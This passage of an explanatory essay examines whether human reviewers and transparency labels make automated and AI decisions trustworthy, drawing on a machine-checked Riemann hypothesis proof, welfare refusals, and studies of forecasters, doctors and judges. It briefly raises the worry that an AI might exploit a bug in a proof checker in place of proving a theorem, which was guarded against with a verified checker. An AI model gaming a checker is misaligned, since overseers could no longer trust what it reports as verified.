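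Newsrooms check some information on readers' behalf, and many now use AI themselves. To reassure readers, publishers have turned to labelling AI content and having a person review it. The German tabloid Express, for example, publishes articles written largely by AI under the byline Klara Indernach, whose initials are the German abbreviation for AI, with a note that its editors have checked the text. Simon, a researcher at the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism in Oxford, argues in *Neither humans-in-the-loop nor transparency labels will save the news media* that neither measure will secure readers' trust. Simon points out that readers may overlook a label, or may trust an accurate article less because of it. Tired editors may approve whatever the software produces, and having them check everything reduces the speed that made AI attractive.

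Readers also have to believe that the checking happens. In a six-country survey by the institute, only about a third of respondents thought that journalists always or often check what generative AI produces. A label does not help readers find out whether an article was checked, because it describes how the newsroom made the article and gives them no evidence to examine.

### A proof too long to read

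Mathematicians recently showed that checking can work very well even when no human reads what is being checked. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, limits how far the count of primes can stray from its expected value. Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that there was no paper, only a four-page note and source code. The code is 17 million lines long, and reading it at one line per second without sleeping would take more than six months.

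Alpöge released the proof in Lean, a language for writing formal proofs. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the fundamental rules of logic. People could in theory do this by hand, but it takes so many steps that they generally leave it to a computer. In Lean, a small program called the kernel has to accept every proof.

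The kernel could itself contain a mistake, so mathematicians export a proof and run it through several other checkers, hoping that a bug in one will not be in the next (Breitner 2026, *Riemann con leche*). In 2026 AI models became very good at finding such bugs, and some people began to worry that an AI would exploit one instead of proving the theorem. Breitner had not seen an AI try this unless somebody asked it to, but he still built con-leche, a checker that has itself been proved unable to accept a false proof.

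The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). By then dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof, and several independent checkers, including con-leche, had accepted it. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports a separate check at the University of Waterloo of all 175,187 files, and the scripts are available to anyone who wants to repeat it. On 25 November a group at Anthropic posted a version of only about 76,000 lines, which six kernels also accepted.

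The only part people still had to read was the statement of the theorem. A computer can confirm that a proof is valid, but not that it proves what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. Someone who writes this in Lean for all "natural numbers" has written a false statement, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

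The mismatch can also be larger. Of 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code, the code for about 38 did not state the main theorem of the accompanying paper, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did. Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library, already had a statement of the Riemann hypothesis, a few lines long, that experts had vetted. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement.

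People can therefore verify something without reading all of it if the part they must read is short and they have good reason to trust the programs that check the rest. Most people who accept the proof still depend on others, as Hardwig would expect, but many separate groups have checked it and anyone with a big enough computer can join them, though many people don't have one. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and he could compile the code only after Anthropic lent him a much larger machine.

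The checks also did not explain the proof. Mathematicians had good reason to believe the theorem before they had a full account of why it was true. Rubinstein's working guide to the proof had reached 265 pages by 22 November and still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove outright.

### Why a benefit claim is harder to check

A checker of this kind would have certified the decision to refuse Bee, because the decision followed from the rule and the record, and nothing in the file showed that the record was false. Unlike a formal proof, which contains everything needed to check it, a decision about a person depends on facts outside the file, such as whether two similar names belong to one man.

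Many decisions also lack exact criteria for correctness. When a lender considers an application, nobody can know whether the applicant will repay, and if the lender refuses, nobody will find out. Members of a parole board may agree on every fact about a prisoner and still disagree about how much risk to accept. Outsiders often can't rerun the process either. Anyone could download Alpöge's code, but Telangana would not release the code of Samagra Vedika.

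Software can still check parts of a decision, such as whether an agency added up a family's income correctly or applied its own published rules. Agencies could let outsiders check those parts without waiting for agreement on the harder questions. But somebody has to compare the record with the family's actual circumstances, and the family can do that only if the agency shows them the record.

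## Control and the feeling of control

A person can take part in a decision, and even feel in charge of it, without controlling it. Checking a record against the facts helps a family only if the result can change the decision. Bee showed that the car belonged to another man, and the officials still refused her. An official who spots a false match but cannot reopen the claim is as unable to change the decision as she was.

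### A test for control

A person controls a decision if judging differently would have changed the outcome, and if they could have known when to judge differently. An office worker who turns down a disconnected thermostat may feel in control, but the room stays just as warm. Someone facing two unlabelled switches, one of which stops a machine, can change what happens but can't tell which switch to press.

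When the officials in Telangana first refused Bee, they could have changed the outcome but had not checked whether the match was correct. Bee, who knew it was wrong, could not change anything.

Having a button to press satisfies only part of the test. Prison staff in Catalonia use a system called RisCanvi to assess how likely inmates are to reoffend. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* describes systems of this type as giving the reviewer one button to accept the assessment and another to modify it. Staff agree with RisCanvi 96.8 percent of the time, although only 18 percent of the inmates it flags go on to reoffend. Staff can change an assessment by pressing the second button, but it is much less clear that they could know when to press it, since an inmate's file may not reveal who will reoffend. A cautious prison service might also want to flag many inmates who will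 never reoffend.

### What a reviewer needs

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue that a person overseeing a system must meet four conditions to reduce its risks. The caseworkers in the table are invented, and the other two reviewers are examples from the paper.

| Condition | What it requires | A reviewer who lacks it |
|---|---|---|
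| Causal power | Being able to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects | A caseworker marks a match as false, but the software ignores the entry |
| Epistemic access | Knowing enough about the case and about what would put it right | A caseworker sees the tag "car owner" but not the name or registration number behind it |
| Self-control | Being able to choose a course of action and carry it out | Someone watches a fleet of driverless cars for so long, with so little happening, that their mind wanders |
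| Fitting intentions | Wanting to do the job properly | A racist admissions officer overrides the system whenever it ranks people of colour highly |

The test for control covers causal power and epistemic access. A reviewer who has both may still let a wrong decision through because of exhaustion, boredom or bad faith. If Masood is right that the government wanted people off the lists, the officials who refused Bee a second time lacked the intention to correct the decision.

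Sterz and colleagues argue that anyone with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for the result. By the same reasoning, a caseworker is not to blame for what the software does if it ignores their entries. People in that position may sense this themselves. In an experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), people oversaw a drone that crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash.

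A measure that strengthens one condition can weaken another. Reviewers who have to justify their decisions may pay closer attention. But Sterz and colleagues warn that if reviewers have to file a report only when they override the system, they may accept an output because they doubt they can explain an override well enough. Telangana's rule on overrides carried this risk.

Asking reviewers to check everything can also backfire. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) ran four workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists oversaw an AI that graded student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier looking for the kinds of mistake the AI tended to make, or making sure borderline cases got a fair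 grade.

### The illusion of control

The drone overseers seem to have noticed when they had little control, but well-known psychology research suggests that people often do not. In *The Illusion of Control*, Langer (1975) defined the illusion as an expectation of personal success "inappropriately higher than the objective probability would warrant".

Clark and Wohl (2021) describe the design of one of Langer's experiments, in which office workers paid $1 for a lottery ticket, a card with a football player on it. Twenty-seven workers chose their own card, and the experimenter handed each of the other 26 a card matched to one that somebody had chosen. The prize was the $53 collected, so a ticket was worth a dollar on average. Shortly before the draw, the experimenter asked the workers how much they would sell their tickets for. Those who had chosen their card asked for more than $8 on average,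 and the others asked for about $2. Langer concluded that choosing a ticket had made people feel more likely to win.

The price of a ticket is an indirect measure of that feeling, because someone who has picked a favourite player may simply want to keep the card. The result has also proved hard to repeat. Kühberger and others (1995), quoted in the statistics blog post *the illusion of the illusion of control* (2015), ran four experiments to replicate findings of this kind and failed each time. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) expected a robust effect but concluded that choice rarely produces an illusion of control in well-controlled experiments. They argue that when it appears to, it is because some participants already believed that the options differed.

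An empty choice will therefore not necessarily convince people that they are in control. There is better evidence that people value a little real control, even when they know how little it is.

### A forecast that people could adjust

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked people to forecast the percentile ranks of 20 real American high school students on a standardised maths test. A student at the 70th percentile did better than about 70 percent of those who took the test. Participants saw nine facts about each student, including the family's socio-economic status and the student's favourite subject, and earned a bonus for accuracy.

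Participants could forecast by themselves or use a statistical model built from the records of thousands of students. The researchers told everyone that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average, and randomly varied how much people could change its forecasts if they chose to use it. They ran the experiment first in a university laboratory with 288 people and then online with 816. Some of the laboratory participants saw the model's forecasts without having to choose whether to use it.

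| What people could do with the model's forecasts | Chose the model, laboratory (%) | Chose the model, online (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Use them unchanged | 32 | 47 |
| Adjust each by up to 10 percentiles | 76 | 71 |
| Overrule 10 of the 20 | 73 | Not tested |
| Adjust each by up to 5 percentiles | Not tested | 71 |
| Adjust each by up to 2 percentiles | Not tested | 68 |

Almost as many people chose to use the forecasts when they could adjust them by up to two percentiles as when they could adjust them by up to ten, although two percentiles can do little about an average error of 17.5. Those limited to two percentiles did not use the full amount, moving the forecasts by 1.33 percentiles on average. This was not the illusion that Langer described, because the researchers had told people the limit in advance. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people wanted some control over the forecast but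 did not particularly want more of it.

The people who could adjust the model also made smaller errors and earned larger bonuses than those who had to use it unchanged or not at all. They did better because a little control made more of them willing to use the model, which forecast better than they did, rather than because of the adjustments themselves.

Another experiment, with 818 people, separated the effect of adjusting the model from the effect of choosing it. In the first round the researchers assigned everybody a method. People who had to use the model unchanged made smaller errors but were less satisfied than people who could adjust it freely. In the second round people chose their own method. Those who adjusted the model by up to ten percentiles were off by 17.9 percentiles on average, and those who left it unchanged by 18.2, a difference small enough to be chance. Those who adjusted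 it freely were off by 20.3, and those who ignored it by 24.5. Better forecasters may have favoured certain methods, so the methods may not account for all of these gaps.

People want to adjust forecasts made by other people as well as those made by algorithms. When Dietvorst and colleagues offered people another participant's forecasts, 21 percent accepted them without the option to adjust them, and 41 percent did when they could adjust them by up to five percentiles. The same option raised acceptance of the algorithm's forecasts from 46 to 69 percent.

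### When adjusting made the forecasts worse

Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, gave the same forecasting task to 292 people in Switzerland, most of them students at a technical university. Participants chose between forecasts from the statistical model and from another person. The researchers picked human forecasts that never differed from the model's by more than two percentiles, and told participants that both sources were equally accurate on average. Some participants had to submit the forecast they received, while others could change it as much as they wanted.

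People who could not change the algorithm's forecast chose to use the algorithm 66 percent of the time. Letting people change the forecast raised that figure by seven percentage points and also raised the average error from 17.4 to 18.0 percentiles. The increase in error is small, but a human check is usually meant to reduce errors.

Participants changed 63 percent of the forecasts, but they changed the least accurate ones less often and by smaller amounts. Sele and Chugunova looked separately at the least accurate quarter, which were off by at least 26 percentiles. Participants adjusted 60 percent of these, compared with 64 percent of the rest, and their average adjustment was 9.6 percentiles, compared with 11.3. Yet people who could adjust the forecasts were more confident in what they submitted, rating their confidence at 48 out of 100 rather than 41. They felt more in control, but they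 lacked the knowledge to use their influence over the result well, and their submissions were less accurate.

The two sets of experiments seem to conflict on whether letting people adjust an algorithm improves the result because the alternatives to the algorithm were different. In the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who rejected the algorithm used their own much worse forecasts, so every extra person who accepted it improved the average. In Sele and Chugunova's experiment, those who rejected it got an equally good forecast from somebody else, so higher uptake could not make up for the accuracy lost through adjustments. Sele and Chugunova also set no limit on adjustments, and unlimited adjustment had done worse than the unchanged model in the earlier research too.

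A rough calculation with rounded figures from these experiments combines the two effects. Suppose the model is off by 18 percentiles, people forecasting alone are off by 24.5, and adjusting adds 0.6 to the model's error. If 47 percent accept a fixed model and the rest forecast alone, the average error is about 21.4. If 70 percent accept an adjustable model, the average falls to about 20.4, so letting people adjust it improves accuracy overall. But if everyone has to use the model, letting them adjust it raises the error from 18 to 18.6.

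That matters for public agencies because a government can order its staff to use the software, as Telangana did. The government then does not need to win their acceptance by letting them adjust the software's output, though reluctant staff might still find ways around the system. Any power to override must be justified by the mistakes it corrects. The participants in these experiments were poorly placed to correct mistakes, since they saw only the facts that the model had already used. An official who visits a claimant's house learns things that are not in the software's data, so these results are weak evidence of how well such an official would do.

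### Whether a human makes a refusal seem fair

Unlike the forecasters, who used an algorithm, Bee was subject to one. A reviewer's power to adjust a decision may not reassure the person it affects. Yurrita, Draws and colleagues tested this in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023). Their 267 participants read about a bank refusing a loan to a fictional applicant called Kim. The researchers randomly varied whether the bank explained the decision, whether an employee oversaw the system, whether Kim could contest the refusal, and whether the loan was for a house or a holiday.

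Human oversight had no detectable effect on how fair people thought the procedure was. The data were about seven times as likely if oversight had no effect as if it had one. Being able to contest the refusal had a strong effect on these fairness ratings. The ratings did not differ significantly between letting Kim send new information to the original decision-maker and letting Kim ask a different human to decide afresh.

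Even an appeal did not make people feel that Kim had much of a voice. On a scale from −3 to 3, the average rating for voice was −1.84 without an appeal, −0.81 when Kim could send new information and −0.65 when a new person would decide. Ratings of Kim's influence over the outcome also stayed below zero. When the researchers asked what would have made the process fairer, 75 of the 267 people wanted more human involvement, including some who had read that an employee was already overseeing the system.

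That oversight was fairly limited, because the employee looked at a case only when the system had low confidence in its decision. A follow-up, *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025), gave the human a larger role. Its 223 participants read about a city that used AI to detect illegal holiday rentals. In one version the process was fully automatic. In the other, the AI only flagged suspicious rentals, and a human weighed the evidence and made the final decision.

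This time, people rated the decision-maker as more able, more benevolent and more honest when it included a human, and rated the process as fairer by about 1.25 points on a seven-point scale. The higher ratings for ability and honesty seemed to account for the difference in fairness, but people gave all the ratings in one sitting, so it is hard to tell which opinion led to which. Benevolence was still rated below zero, at −0.49 with a human and −1.68 without one.

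Yurrita and colleagues think the results differ partly because the human in the follow-up made the decision, whereas the bank employee only supervised a machine. They cite an earlier study by Wang and others, which also found no detectable effect on fairness when a human supervised every decision. This explanation is plausible, but the follow-up also concerned a city rather than a bank and measured opinions differently. An experiment that varied only the human's role would show whether that role affects the results.

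All of these participants judged a description and had no loan or rental of their own at stake. They did not find out whether the bank employee or city official ever corrected a mistake. In the follow-up, a few lines about a human making the final decision raised the ratings. An agency could write the same lines about an official who approves whatever the software produces.

People who might face such a system asked for more than that. Yurrita and others interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes, and participants wanted help understanding a decision, support in contesting it and clarity about who was responsible for it.

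### What the feeling is worth

The feeling of fair treatment may have value in itself. According to research on procedural justice, people judge a decision partly by how it was made, including whether they had a chance to speak, whether the same rules applied to everyone and whether mistakes could be corrected. Even a good review will not change the outcome for most people whom an accurate system turns down. For them, being able to see the process as fair may be the main benefit of review, and it may spare them some resentment.

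The feeling of control also affects what people will accept. If an algorithm makes fewer mistakes than the officials it replaces, but the public rejects it as unfair, more people end up with wrong decisions. An agency that expects a hostile reaction may never try it. Dietvorst and colleagues showed that giving people a little control can persuade them to use a better forecast. This is not deceptive if people know how much control they are getting.

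Reassurance about human involvement is harmful when it is false. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) use the term for language about human involvement that shows an AI system in the best possible light without disclosing its possible downsides. They compare it to greenwashing, in which companies make their products sound kinder to the environment than they are. They argue that "human in the loop" suggests safety but leaves open what the human sees, when they can step in and whether stepping in has any effect.

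Wilson and colleagues object partly to the word "loop". A remotely controlled robot has a real loop, in which information flows from the sensors to the operator and instructions flow back to the machine. They argue that decision-making systems generally have no such return path. In everyday speech, being kept in the loop means only being kept informed, without necessarily being expected to act. The phrase can therefore make someone who merely receives information sound like someone in control.

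False reassurance does the most harm when it stops people from looking more closely. Wilson and colleagues quote Green, who argues that policies requiring human oversight let agencies adopt flawed algorithms and "shirk accountability for any harms that result". They also point out that some European rights apply only when a decision is fully automated, so adding a human with only a nominal role could take those rights away.

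Their paper is an argument, not an experiment, so it does not measure whether people ask fewer questions after hearing about a human reviewer. The loan experiment suggests that the public can be hard to fool, because mentioning oversight did not help the bank. The holiday-rental experiment is more worrying, because people responded to the claim that a human made the final decision, and that claim is easy to make about a nominal reviewer. Regulators and software buyers may be a more important audience than the public, because they ask for evidence on everyone else's behalf and could stop asking.

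In an invented example, an agency refuses 1,000 claims, 100 of them wrongly. Thirty of the wrongly refused families appeal, and 15 win their benefit. The agency then adds a line to its letters saying that an official has reviewed the decision, although the official signs everything. If ten of the 30 families decide not to appeal because of that line, and half of the other 20 win, only ten families get their benefit. The line may comfort many of the 900 people whom the agency was right to refuse, but five more families go without a benefit they were owed.

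Whether reassurance is acceptable depends a good deal on whether people would still feel reassured if they knew the facts. The online forecasters knew they could move a forecast by only two percentiles, and most of them still preferred to have that power. A claimant who learned that the reviewing official had signed every refusal that year, including the ones that later proved wrong, would probably feel cheated. An agency confident in its reviewers could print on the letter how many wrong refusals they had caught and missed.

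## When a human reviewer improves decisions

Counting the wrong refusals that reviewers catch shows only part of their effect, because reviewers also overturn correct decisions. The same official might restore one eligible family's food card and cancel another eligible family's card. If all errors count the same, review is worth having only when reviewers correct more errors than they introduce.

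### Corrections and new mistakes

Suppose a machine makes yes-or-no decisions and gets a share e of them wrong. A reviewer looks at every decision, corrects a share d of the wrong ones and wrongly overturns a share f of the right ones. The reviewer removes an error in e × d of all cases and adds one in (1 − e) × f. Review therefore reduces errors when:

e × d > (1 − e) × f

The table applies this to 10,000 hypothetical benefit claims. The careful reviewer corrects 40 percent of the machine's errors and overturns 1 percent of its correct decisions. The hasty reviewer corrects 20 percent and overturns 2 percent.

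| Machine's error rate | Reviewer | Errors before review | Errors corrected | New errors | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Careful | 500 | 200 | 95 | 395 |
| 5% | Hasty | 500 | 100 | 190 | 590 |
| 1% | Careful | 100 | 40 | 99 | 159 |

When the machine is wrong 5 percent of the time, the careful reviewer reduces the number of errors and the hasty one increases it. When the machine is wrong only 1 percent of the time, even the careful reviewer adds more errors than they correct, because 10,000 decisions include only 100 errors to find and 9,900 correct decisions that the reviewer could wrongly overturn. The careful reviewer makes results worse once the machine's error rate falls below about 2.4 percent. This calculation assumes that the reviewer treats both machines alike. In practice, people might improve results by overturning a better machine less often, or worsen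 them by checking it less closely.

At the 5 percent error rate, the careful reviewer overrides the machine 295 times and the hasty one 290 times, but 68 percent of the careful reviewer's overrides are right, compared with 34 percent of the hasty reviewer's. An agency that tracked only how often its reviewers disagreed with the machine could not tell the two apart. For yes-or-no decisions, the condition above is met when more than half of the overrides are right.

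This model gives all errors equal weight, although refusing food to a family that needs it is usually worse than giving cheap rice to one that is slightly too well off. Suppose that in the table's last row all 100 of the machine's errors are wrongful refusals, and all 99 of the reviewer's new errors are payments to people who don't qualify. The reviewer then prevents 40 wrongful refusals but adds 99 wrongful payments. This does more good than harm if a wrongful refusal is more than about two and a half times as harmful as a wrongful payment. If the reviewer's new errors were also refusals, there would be 59 more wrongful refusals than without the reviewer, and no benefit to offset them.

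### Whether two must be better than one

Many people assume that a human and a machine together must do better than either alone, because each will catch some of the other's mistakes. This may be why most of Quinnipiac's respondents wanted both to read their medical scans.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and AI performed separately and together. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (measured as Hedges' g), but worse by 0.23 than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

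The average combines two opposite results. People and AI together did better than either alone when people were better than the AI at the task (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the split with an earlier set of experiments. In one task, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. The AI alone was right 73 percent of the time, people alone 55 percent, and people with the AI's advice 69 percent. In another, people identified birds in photographs. The AI alone was again right 73 percent of the time, but people alone were right 81 percent of the time, and people with the AI's help 90 percent. To reach 90 percent, they must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors in every 100 pictures.

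The argument for combining human and machine judgment assumes that humans and machines make different mistakes, which is often true. It also assumes that the person can tell which of them is right in a particular case, which fails for some tasks. Someone who knows birds can see from a picture that the AI has named the wrong one. But a fake hotel review may look just like a real one, so a person who disagrees with the AI has little to go on and is more often wrong than the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine.

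Combining the two works better when nobody has to make that judgement. *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, from the Max Planck Society, describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 written cases. Pooled diagnoses from humans and AI models were more accurate than those from either group alone, because the two made systematically different errors that cancelled out. But pooling diagnoses differs greatly from having one official review a machine's output. In more than 95 percent of the systems in the 2024 meta-analysis, a human received the machine's advice and then made the final decision.

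Most of those experiments used AI that is now obsolete, so the same researchers repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text and images. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, drew on 420 papers and found much the same pattern. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the smaller set of results that also tested the AI alone, the combination did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35).

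AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction for this analysis, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so it probably contains some mistakes. The results also vary so much between experiments that the average is a poor guide to any particular system. Still, the combinations tended to do better when humans and AI handled different parts of a task than when both did all of it, a pattern worth testing further. In the food-card case, software would search 30 databases for possible matches, and an official would go and find out whether the family has a car.

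### Good advice that doctors turned down

Doctors now have access to models that can diagnose written cases more accurately than they do. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 97 participants, three-quarters of them kidney specialists, diagnosed difficult kidney cases. Some worked without AI. The others gave their own diagnoses, then saw a suggestion from OpenAI's GPT-5 and could change their answers. An answer counted as correct if the right diagnosis was among the participant's top three.

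The table shows this trial alongside three others. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes the 2024 trial, in which 50 doctors worked on written cases with or without a language model that is now long out of date. Bentegeac and colleagues summarise the trials by Everett and by Qazi. The figures are percentages, but the trials scored answers differently, so only comparisons within a row are very meaningful.

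| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney cases, 2026 | 37.2 | 57.5 | 77.1 |
| General cases, 2024 | 74 | 76 | 16 points above doctors without AI |
| Everett and others, 2026 | 75 | 82 or 85, depending on the workflow | 90 |
| Qazi and others, 2026, after a course in using AI | 42.6 | 71.4 | Not given |

AI clearly helped the doctors in three of the four trials, but in every trial that reported a result for the AI alone, the doctors using it did worse than the AI. In the kidney trial, doctors lost accuracy by keeping wrong answers when GPT-5 was right. Of the 178 cases in which the doctor was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right, the doctors switched to a correct answer in 85 and stayed wrong in 93. If GPT-5 had been making the decisions and the doctors reviewing them, the doctors would have overturned those 93 correct decisions, the kind of error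 that f represents in the formula.

This doesn't show that hospitals should let a model diagnose patients by itself. A written case contains the relevant facts, already sorted, and has one right answer. With a real patient, somebody has to decide what to ask, notice what the patient leaves out and choose which tests are worth doing. A doctor may still be needed for that work, even one who is worse than the model at solving written cases.

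*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a large trial in Kenya that tested AI advice on real patients. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who treat patients after a three-year diploma, to work with or without a language model. The model read the officer's notes during the visit and raised a red alert if something looked wrong or harmful. The model was therefore reviewing the officer's decisions, and the officer could accept or ignore its corrections.

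The trial enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of patients whose officer had the model and 2.0 percent of the others. After adjustment for differences between officers and clinics, the estimated risk of failure was lower with the model, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. Officers with the model did write better notes and were more likely to record an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan.

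Experts then examined 1,000 of the red alerts. They rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92 percent of cases. The officers followed it fully in only 19.5 percent and partly in another 57.3 percent, and the experts considered 71.6 percent of the officers' responses unjustified. Some officers may have had good reasons they didn't record in the notes, such as a patient being unable to pay for a test. Even so, unused advice is one likely reason the model made so little difference to patients.

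### Bad advice that reviewers accepted

Reviewers raise f when they reject good advice and lower d when they accept bad advice. The clearest evidence of automation bias in medicine comes from a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* describes in detail. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

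When the suggestion was right, the radiologists rated about 80 percent of the mammograms correctly, whatever their experience. When it was wrong, the least experienced got 19.8 percent right, the moderately experienced 24.8 percent and the most experienced 45.5 percent. Even for professionals, seeing the image itself was not enough to reliably catch a wrong suggestion. A real product might be wrong much less often than the 12 times in 40 in this study, but its users would then have even less reason to expect an error.

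The doctors in the kidney trial seem to have been much harder to mislead. Of their 69 answers that were right at first, only one became wrong after a wrong suggestion from GPT-5. They had written down their own diagnosis before they saw the suggestion, which may have made them more willing to stand by that diagnosis. The comparison probably overstates how hard they were to mislead, though, because the 69 seem to include cases in which GPT-5 was also right.

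Asking people to give their own answer before they see the AI's may also have a drawback. In the kidney trial, doctors who were about to see GPT-5's suggestion got 25.4 percent of their first answers right, compared with 37.2 percent for doctors who worked without it. They may have tried less hard because they knew help was coming, although the trial was not designed to test this.

More accurate AI can also make people less careful. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a 2022 experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a high-quality AI read CVs less carefully, and performed worse, than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one. In the formula, lowering e also lowered d. An agency that buys more accurate software and keeps the same reviewers should therefore not expect them to catch the same share of its errors.

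The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people also defer more to a machine when its output is harder to check. It adds that explanations do not reliably protect people from wrong advice and can occasionally make them trust it more. This fits the earlier finding that explanations help mainly when they make checking easier.

Automation bias does not appear everywhere. In a trial reported in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers compared the notes of doctors who had help from a chatbot with those of doctors who did not. The two sets were barely distinguishable in a statistical test, so the doctors were evidently not copying the chatbot's output. They may have considered its assessments carefully or ignored them.

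### What the reviewer knows

The best evidence that reviewers can catch a machine's errors comes from a fault in a child-protection tool. In August 2016 Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, gave its child-abuse hotline staff a tool that scored each call from 1 to 20 for risk to the children. Staff used the score, the caller's account and the county's records to decide which calls to investigate. If the tool predicted a high enough risk that a child would have to leave home, staff needed a supervisor's approval to decline to investigate.

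For some time, a fault in the tool caused it to process some data incorrectly, often recording a zero for families that had a history, so some of the scores it displayed were wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) later calculated the correct scores and compared them with what staff did. An ethics board would not have allowed the researchers to introduce such errors deliberately.

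Staff often noticed when a score was too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those that should have scored higher and around 30 percent of the rest. They also seem to have chosen well. When social workers visited the families, they accepted more than half of the underestimated cases for services, compared with 15 percent of the other cases in that range.

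Staff did less well with scores that were too high. They investigated 66 percent of all the calls that the tool flagged as needing a supervisor's approval to drop, and still investigated 57 percent of those it flagged by mistake. The difference suggests that they recognised some of the false alarms.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think staff succeeded largely because they could open the county's records and see the correct history. Staff also had time to look, and had learned to read those records before the tool existed. The researchers could not vary these conditions, so they cannot say which mattered most. The fault was also easy to see, because someone who finds three earlier reports in a family's file can tell that a zero is wrong without understanding a statistical model. The mistake about Bee's husband was just as easy to see, but nobody had looked.

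*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) reports that extra information did not help most judges in a large city in the eastern United States decide which defendants to release before trial. Between 2016 and early 2020, these judges had advice from an algorithm that scored the risk of missing court or being arrested again. They also saw details that the algorithm did not use, such as signs of mental illness. They overrode about 12 percent of the algorithm's recommendations to release and more than half of its recommendations to detain.

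It is hard to tell whether such overrides are right, because nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Angelova and colleagues addressed this by using the court's roughly random assignment of cases to judges. Lenient judges release many people whom strict judges would hold, which shows how such people behave when released. The researchers then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80 percent of defendants, for example, they estimated how many would have misbehaved if the algorithm had picked the 80 percent with the lowest risk.

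Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70 percent chose their overrides no better than chance. Overall, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent. But the remaining 10 percent beat the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues did, and for similar defendants, so the difference lay in how they used the information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the others gave more weight to demographic factors such as race.

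Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 cases from a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge chose between cash bail and release without a deposit. In a randomly chosen half of the cases, the judge saw a recommendation based on a risk score. Seeing it raised the judge's rate of agreement with the recommendation from about 70 to 75 percent but did not make the judge's decisions detectably more accurate. The researchers estimate that the tool alone would have done worse than the judge, mainly by demanding cash from more people who would have behaved well without it. These results are interim, and the researchers present them mainly to illustrate their method.

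The two studies can both be right because they measured different things. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, so they tested only whether judges could pick out the riskier defendants. Ben-Michael and colleagues compared whole decisions, including how strict they were, and the Wisconsin tool was stricter than the judge. A judge who is worse at ranking defendants can still make fewer mistakes than a tool whose threshold for cash bail is too low. But the county could also correct that by raising the threshold.

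The Wisconsin researchers also calculated how the answer depends on the harm of each error. For missed court dates, the judge alone is clearly preferable to the tool alone if an unnecessary demand for cash is at least 1.63 times as bad as releasing someone who then fails to appear. For violent crime the threshold is 0.35, so the judge is preferable even if releasing someone who then commits a violent crime is almost three times as bad as an unnecessary demand for cash. Below these ratios the data do not show which is better. The question therefore remains open for the many people who would consider such a release far more than three times as bad.

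### Gender in a recruiter's shortlist

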